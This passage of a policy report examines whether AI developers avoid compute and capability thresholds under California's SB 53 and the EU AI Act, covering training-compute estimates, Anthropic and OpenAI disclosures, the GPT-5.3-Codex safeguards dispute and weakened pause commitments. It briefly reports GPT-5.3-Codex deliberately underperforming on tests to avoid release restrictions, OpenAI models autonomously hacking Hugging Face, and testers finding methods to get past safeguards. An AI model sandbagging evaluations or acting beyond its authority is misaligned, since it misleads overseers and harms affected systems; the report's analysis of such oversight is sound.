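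| AI training compute | Only for small cuts | About $2 million by the estimate used earlier | Doubtful at the frontier, more likely for cheap models |
| AI company revenue | Only by shifting sales between years | Fuller duties and civil penalties | Yes, since the product stays the same |
| AI capability tests | Yes, since the developer chooses the tests | Possibly large, if safeguards delay a release | Yes, since the product stays the same |

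Training compute has most in common with bank assets, because a small cut does a firm little harm but a large one does a lot. The bank figures can therefore be used for a rough forecast. If, without any rule, the 200 or so models projected for 2030 would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, about eight would be no more than 10% above the lower threshold. If 43% of those stayed below it instead, the same share as for the banks, there would be three or four cases of avoidance. The number would be higher if models clustered near the threshold or if the duties became more expensive.

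AI developers also move through the range near a threshold much faster than banks. The average bank in Alvero and colleagues' study grew by 7.7% a year, and at that rate a bank would take about 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion. Training compute that grows fourfold a year rises by the same 10% in about 25 days.

California's rule also makes it less useful to drop back below the threshold after crossing it, because a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a "frontier developer" when it trains a smaller one. French firms, by contrast, could escape their duties by shrinking again. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, modeled the French duties as a one-off cost plus a continuing payroll tax. Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had recently had 50 or more employees still clustered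 at 49, which suggests that the continuing cost mattered. An AI developer does much of the work of writing a safety framework the first time, so its incentive to avoid the threshold should be strongest before its first large model.

Even with more models to count, bunching would be harder to detect in AI than among banks or French firms, because developers often increase compute several-fold from one model to the next. A developer that goes from 4 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 operations leaves a gap just above the threshold without trying to avoid it, much as a merging bank does.

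Misreporting could be a problem too. Developers calculate their own training compute, and without something like France's payroll records, an outsider could not easily tell whether a reported figure of 9 x 10^25 FLOP was accurate. Cloud providers' usage records could help check developers who rent their chips, but those who own their data centres would be harder to check.

Revenue is harder to misstate, because auditors and tax authorities check it for other reasons. It is also hard to hold down for long, because investors in a fast-growing AI company would want revenue to keep growing.

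Thresholds based on capability tests are the easiest to avoid because the developer, like the French employers, supplies the measurement that determines whether it has extra duties.

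## Did the leading developers keep their training runs below the compute lines?

All the leading American developers have trained models well above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. xAI has also clearly passed California's threshold of 10^26, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell short of it, and it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's recent models passed it.

### Estimates for the main releases

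Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures come from outsiders. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations in training, and the list had 33 entries in mid-2025. Where it can, Epoch calculates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores. It grades each estimate as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The table adds a figure for Grok 4 from a later Epoch AI summary, and a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, about the 2026 models.

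| Release | Model | Estimated operations | Basis and confidence | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 x 10^25 | Chips and training time; low | Yes | No |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 x 10^25 | Benchmarks and chips; low | Yes | Probably not |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 1.6 x 10^25 | Benchmarks; low | Probably | No |
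| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 x 10^25 | Benchmarks; low | Yes | Probably not |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 x 10^25 | Benchmarks; low | Yes | Probably not |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 x 10^25 | Parameters and data; high | Yes | No |
| August 2024 | Grok 2 (xAI) | 3.0 x 10^25 | Chips and training time; high | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 x 10^26 | Chips and training time; high | Yes | Yes |
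| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 x 10^25, range 1.1 to 10 | Company comments on cost; low | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 x 10^25 | Low; cluster size suggests more | Yes | Uncertain |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No figure | Google's resources; speculative | Probably | Unknown |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 x 10^26, range 0.5 to 2 | Comparison with other models; speculative | Yes | Uncertain |
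| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 x 10^26 | No grade given | Yes | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch's judgement | Probably | Uncertain |
| 2026 | Most Claude models (Anthropic) | Below 10^26, often well below | McCandlish's statement | Not stated | No |

The GPT-4.5 entry shows how far apart two estimates of the same model can be. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the run at 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the smallest cluster and shortest run would give:

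40,000 chips x 7.8 million seconds x 4 x 10^14 ≈ 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP

The largest cluster and longest run would give 5.7 x 10^26 operations. Even the low figure is almost twice the 6.4 x 10^25 in Epoch's list, and it is above California's threshold, while the listed figure is below it. The chip-based estimate is probably better, since Epoch says it has more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations.

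### Is there a cluster just below either line?

Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate. These estimates show no gap just above the European threshold of 10^25, as we would expect if developers were avoiding it. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 x 10^25, where a developer would have the most reason to trim a run. Five of them came out after EU negotiators settled on the threshold in December 2023. None is from the leading American developers, whose main models were already well past the threshold.

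One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is included partly because of an assumption. Its developer, the American start-up Inflection, said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out at 8.4 x 10^24. Epoch entered 1.0 x 10^25 instead because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much compute.

The list starts at 10^25, so it can't show whether unusually many models fall just below that threshold. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they exceed it. Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, was slightly below the threshold by Meta's account. But a few months earlier Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which was at almost four times the threshold, so it had little reason to keep a video model under it.

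At California's threshold of 10^26, 23 of the 25 estimates are below and two are above. However, 18 of the 23 models came out before February 2025, when Grok 3 became the first model known to have passed 10^26. A fairer comparison, starting with Grok 3 and adding Grok 4, has five models below the threshold and three above. One of the five, GPT-4.5, may actually be above it, and another, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it.

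None of the estimates lies between 6.4 x 10^25 and 1.5 x 10^26. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties with the smallest cut in compute would stop at 9 or 9.5 x 10^25, and no model on the list appears to have been trained with that amount.

This is weak evidence because the sample is far too small. If 43% of the models that would have landed just above the line moved below it, as with American banks at $10 billion in assets, we would need about 40 models within 10% of the line, all measured exactly, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Epoch's list has no models that close to 10^26.

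The estimates are also too rough. Epoch tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 x 10^25 operations could easily be estimated at 4 x 10^25 or 2 x 10^26. Five of the listed models are within a factor of 2.2 of California's threshold, and only one of those, Behemoth, has a high-precision estimate.

The benchmark method is also weak at detecting avoidance because it relies on the assumption that a capable model took a lot of compute. If a developer cut its compute to stay under a threshold and recovered the performance by other means, the method would overestimate the compute and could put the model above the line. In Epoch's own test, the benchmark scores of DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model, implied 4.6 times as much compute as it had used.

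### Did anything change when the rules did?

Growth in training compute did pause while the first American threshold was in force. President Biden's order, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26, lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, starting from GPT-4's level in March 2023, the largest models would have passed 10^26 around March 2024. Instead, the highest estimate for any model released in 2024 was 3.8 x 10^25. Grok 3 came out on February 17, 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order, and GPT-4.5 followed ten days later.

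Both runs must have started while the order's reporting duty applied, although the timing looks suspicious. Even with 200,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, Grok 3's 4.6 x 10^26 operations would have taken more than two months. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5's run lasted at least three months.

A shortage of large clusters explains the pause better than an effort to avoid reporting does. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any single cluster could supply, so the company had to train it across several. Models from 2024 also stayed below 40% of the threshold, much lower than they needed to be to avoid a report.

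No such comparison is possible yet for the later dates, because the EU's duties began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, both after Epoch's list ends. Estimates for 2026 models are scarce, so Anthropic's disclosure is more valuable than a single company's statement would normally be.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute went into Anthropic's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that many used far fewer.

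The claim about most Claude models comes from McCandlish's own post, but some accounts give a different origin. 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire item, attributes it to Anthropic as a company. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, credits a research post that Anthropic published the same day. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that the claim came from McCandlish. In the research post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss, the prediction error of its models after the first and usually largest stage of training. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published similar figures in November and suggested using them to set common limits on AI development.

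According to backslashN, McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The figure is therefore comparable with California's threshold, which also counts those stages.

McCandlish did not give figures for individual models. Nesov guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, were above 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and perhaps Opus 5, would then be below the line. Even if Nesov is right about all the large models, McCandlish's statement about "most" models could be true, because Anthropic released many smaller ones in 2026.

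The statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Training any of the three internal models could have taken more than 10^26 operations, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes developers of unreleased models.

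Four days before McCandlish's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, gave a much higher figure, saying that leading models use about 10^27 operations. He was objecting to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic supports. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his figure but doesn't name a model or give a calculation to support it.

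The two claims can both be true if Sacks meant only the largest runs. Grok 4, at 5 x 10^26 operations, was still the largest known run in the Epoch AI summary, which includes polling data from July 2026. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of almost 5 x 10^27 by the time Sacks spoke, so a run of 10^27 would not be surprising. Nesov expects the large training run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 x 10^27. But 10^27 is a poor estimate for the models that most customers use. If a typical Claude model took 5 x 10^25 operations, Sacks's figure would be 20 times too high.

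### Why a leading model might need less compute

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a leading developer choosing a smaller run. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each new whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. But GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

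Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems, and tripling the compute for this later stage helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining.

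Epoch illustrates the savings with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million for later training. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the later training would add $4 million. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, about a ninth of the original total.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and made an even better model. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models take longer and cost more, good training problems take time to collect, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI probably regarded GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was a disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

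The 10^26 threshold probably doesn't explain GPT-5's size. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Biden's executive order had been revoked and California's legislature was still debating SB 53. OpenAI also didn't cut its overall compute. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of this spending went on experiments, which do not count towards the final model's training total.

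The compute savings from reinforcement learning should also shrink. Epoch cites an estimate that the compute used for this training grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining compute in eight months, and each further increase then adds a lot to the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

A larger model also costs more to run each time it answers. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. Nesov argued in an earlier post that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of the newest servers, around the middle or end of 2026. Epoch is less sure that this mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model, then distilled it into a cheaper one.

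Customers seem to prefer cheaper models. In July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models among companies that use the payment card Ramp, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8, according to figures reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison thinks Fable's cost has made it less popular.

But serving costs depend on a model's size, while the thresholds measure training compute. A developer can halve the number of parameters and train on twice as much data without changing the training compute. Serving costs are a good reason to build a smaller model, but they don't explain why its training run would stay below 10^26.

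McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms instead of more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Data from OpenAI fit this explanation. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed dataset drawn from the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

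Reinforcement learning cannot have caused the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. The remaining explanations are larger pretraining runs, better data and better methods, and we can't separate their effects using the OpenAI figures alone. Anthropic's loss fell too, and McCandlish's statement rules out very large runs for most of its models. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. If so, a model that would once have taken 3 x 10^26 operations to train could then be trained with 10^26, which is California's threshold.

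There is some circumstantial evidence that California's compute threshold influenced Anthropic. In early 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be "much bigger" (recorded in Willison, 2025). California adopted the threshold that September, and most Claude models stayed below it the following year.

However, the size of the gap is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid the threshold. Suppose Anthropic wanted a run of 10^26 operations and stopped at half that. By the earlier calculation, with compute at $200 million per 10^26 operations, it would give up about $39 million in profit to save about $2 million in compliance costs. That makes little sense when a run of 9.9 x 10^25 operations would also have stayed below the threshold.

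McCandlish also said that the 10^25 threshold Anthropic supports might affect the company more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. It would be strange for a company to lobby for a lower threshold while shrinking its models to stay under the existing one. If Mythos and Fable are above 10^26, as Nesov guesses, Anthropic already has the main duties of a large frontier developer. Keeping its other models below that threshold would mostly let it avoid a transparency report for each one.

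Better algorithms and reinforcement learning therefore explain most of what is known about runs below 10^26, which makes these models cases of incidental non-coverage. However, Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from the larger Mythos model. If so, some of Opus 4.8's ability came from compute that its own total may leave out. Epoch raises a similar question about whether to count the compute of large models that generate training data for smaller ones, and it remains unsettled.

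### Fewer large models than forecast?

If many developers were avoiding the thresholds, the number of models above them should fall below forecasts that don't account for avoidance. The main academic forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025). It projects the total compute available for AI, assigns 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

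| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

If the number of models grew at a steady percentage rate from the April 2025 counts to these medians, there would be about 63 models above 10^25 and 10 above 10^26 by December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts faster growth at the higher threshold. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

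The number of models above 10^25 FLOP had reached 33 by mid-2025, but that was too soon after the forecast to test it. Three models have public estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Counting GPT-4.5 would make four, and the large Claude models of 2026 would add two or three more if Nesov is right. That total is below even Epoch's conservative scenario, but it leaves out any large models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI since mid-2025 whose compute nobody has estimated. The true number could well be above 10.

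The total also looks smaller because Epoch counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a pretraining run, so several Claude Opus releases might add only one to the total. McCandlish was presumably counting each release.

If the shortfall is real, avoidance may not be the cause. Kumar and Manning warned that their forecast would be too high if the rules made companies less willing to release models above a threshold. But they also based the split between large and small models on data that end in 2023, before developers discovered how much they could gain from reinforcement learning, so the forecast would have overestimated the number of large runs even if no government had set a threshold.

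If fewer models exceed the line, fewer developers also have a reason to stay below it. The earlier estimate of three or four cases of avoidance near 10^26 was based on about 200 models exceeding that line by 2030. Epoch's conservative scenario has 61, which would reduce the estimate to about one.

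## Do developers avoid capability thresholds by how they test, read or rewrite them?

A developer can stay below a capability threshold without using less compute, because it sets the threshold, chooses the tests, and interprets its own policy. It can also rewrite that policy.

### How a company decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical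 one.

Before a major release, staff run automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the results against other evidence and recommends what to do. Top management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. It is unclear who does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

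The choice of tests gives a company its first chance to avoid a threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model for writing software, the company explains that a model had to reach the pass mark on three different hacking tests before it would count as High. Suppose that a truly dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and that the results are independent. Its chance of passing all three is:

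0.9 x 0.9 x 0.9 ≈ 73%

The company would miss the danger 27% of the time, and a fourth test would raise that to 34%. Real test results tend to rise and fall together, so the true figures would be lower. But a company can still make a threshold harder to reach by adding a test, without making any single test more lenient.

Small differences in test scores can also matter. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its hacking was not consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency test, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102. The models differed more clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

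Some of OpenAI's choices make its tests stricter. For example, it counts a model's refusal to answer a biology question as a success, so that a cautious model does not look less capable than it is. But a model may hold back its abilities in ways that are harder to spot. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on purpose, in some cases with reasoning that referred to avoiding restrictions on its release. A model could therefore be judged below a threshold without anyone at the company intending it.

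Tests can also miss a danger nobody thought to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then used those failures to write new tests.

### What companies have declared, and what it cost them

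Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times since May 2025 that a model had reached one of their thresholds, often before they were sure. Companies would rarely make such announcements if they were using this discretion to stay below their thresholds.

| Date | Model | Company's judgment | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out serious help with biological and similar weapons | Filters on weapons questions, tighter security for the model's parameters | None known; protections started at launch |
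| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High in biology | Automated monitoring of conversations | None known |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Monitoring, identity checks for some users | Full access for outside software developers came later |
| September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity | Extra compute for monitoring | OpenAI paused a large training run |
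| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Treated as reaching the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards for that level | None known |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Below the higher threshold, for novel weapons | None from this threshold | None known |

OpenAI chose the stricter rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High. Irregular, an outside security company, had tested the model on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the High rating.

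Fortune (2026) reported that the rating led OpenAI to hold back full access for outside developers and set up a programme for trusted security professionals. The monitoring also interfered with legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the responses it flagged were actually risky. But customers could use the model in OpenAI's own coding product from the first day, so the company lost little by being cautious.

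OpenAI also decided the safeguards were good enough, although outside testers had broken some of them. The UK AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to find a method that got past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI's other testers found six methods that worked on every sample request they were given. The company judged that these methods did not justify stopping the launch, partly because it could still detect and ban people who used them.

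A Critical rating is much more expensive. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. For every $100 million of monitored work, that is $20 million, ten times the $2 million compliance cost used earlier for the AI Act.

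OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in its *Path to Astra*. In February, being unable to rule out High had been enough for OpenAI to apply that rating. It tested for another 25 days before confirming Critical, although it paused the training run in the meantime.

The Mythos 5.2 judgment is harder to assess, because no threshold was crossed and outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

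### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model's High cyber rating called for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that was good at hacking might disable the company's controls.

OpenAI put the first set of safeguards in place. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of omitting the second and thereby breaking its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied.

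The argument is about a table in the Preparedness Framework that describes the risk from a High cyber model in one column and lists the safeguards it needs in the next. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

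OpenAI called this wording ambiguous in a note in the system card, and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so in its view the safeguards were not required.

This reading has some merit. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "risk-specific", and if the risk arises only when a model is autonomous, guarding against it when the model is not has little point. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and the wording supports him. OpenAI limited the requirement to large-scale internal use and could have added autonomy in the same line if it had wanted a second condition.

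Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists a model's lack of autonomy as an argument the company can use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to make the argument, with evidence, in a formal safeguards report, instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

OpenAI would have struggled to do so. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, which its spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed. It monitored how staff used the model only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

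The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. The model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, but OpenAI itself described signs of better long-term autonomy in the simulated networks, and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

OpenAI therefore used two different standards of proof in the same document. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure this properly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the disputed safeguards would have been required on either reading.

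No public penalty had followed by July, when the dispute resurfaced. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even a successful case might not have changed much, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when it needs to, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. OpenAI could probably have avoided the accusation by publishing its clarification as an amendment before the launch. That would have been a legal way around the requirement and would have taken almost no effort.

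The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Several experts thought the models had also reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had, and Johnston noted that the definition again left room for dispute because it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels".

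### A separate document for the law

On May 28, 2026, between the two rounds of this dispute, OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI now designates it as its framework under SB 53, and it is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

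The two documents describe dangerous hacking abilities in almost the same words, but they attach different promises to them.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| High cyber capability | Specific safeguards against misuse and misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level |
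| Critical cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Same general duty, with no specific promise to halt |
| Areas covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

The new document doesn't include the clause at the centre of the February dispute, or any equivalent. If a similar model came out today, the Midas Project would find it harder to argue that leaving out misalignment safeguards broke SB 53. It would have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable by OpenAI's own judgment, or that OpenAI had made misleading statements, which the law also forbids.

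OpenAI had other reasons to write a separate document. The company has to satisfy both California and the EU, and the Preparedness Framework does not cover every risk they ask about. The new framework is stricter in some ways, because it applies to much smaller disasters and adds manipulation and loss of control. It also refers to the Preparedness Framework, so a court might still use the older document to interpret it.

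But as a result, OpenAI's most specific promises are no longer in the document it offers for legal enforcement. SB 53 encourages this, because a company that promises more in its framework has more ways to break the law. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that even the more specific document did not guarantee any mitigation practices.

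### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a model is the most expensive one a company can make. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, but the companies' own policies support the finding, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI.

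Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to keep developing a model only if the risk was High or lower with safeguards in place. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken literally, that wording would let the company resume once it had written the safeguards down. But the framework elsewhere still requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so writing them down is not enough to comply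 with the policy as a whole.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far standards can fall in one step, but if two companies had the same rule, each could move closer to the other's weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether its own change was safe.

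The Future of Life Institute told Google DeepMind to reverse its retreat on pausing, and found it unclear whether anyone there could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the company could declare a model dangerous and release it anyway. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published full frameworks.

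Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would do so only if well-funded competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

This is a reasonable position on how a pause would work best. It is a less convincing reason to withdraw a promise, because the companies already had competitors when they made it. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, most obviously by letting rivals gain ground. The companies may have expected rivals or governments to adopt similar rules, and changed their minds when that didn't happen.

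Developers have also paused training without being required to. OpenAI stopped its largest planned training run in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next one to January 2027. By November, OpenAI had added rules for training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it resumed too soon.

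### What kind of avoidance is this?

The clearest form of arbitrage would be weakening a test to keep a dangerous model below a threshold, and none of these cases fits that description. With the High thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the stricter rating when they were unsure. But those ratings rarely delayed a release, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a rating would delay a release by several months.

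The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute looks more like OpenAI relaxing a commitment once it became binding. OpenAI accepted the rating and most of its consequences, then claimed an exception for the one safeguard it was not ready to provide. It published the exception in the same document that announced the release. The timing suggests that the requirement influenced how OpenAI read its own wording, although the company may have meant the clause that way from the beginning.

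The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to regulatory arbitrage. OpenAI kept its detailed policy for internal use and gave the state a more general one, which reduced its legal exposure without requiring it to change any model. Its motive is uncertain, because it might have written one document for two sets of laws even if it wasn't trying to avoid anything. Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises to pause mostly in the open, since Anthropic gave its reasons and OpenAI published the new conditions. The weaker promises still reduce safety if a company uses them to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

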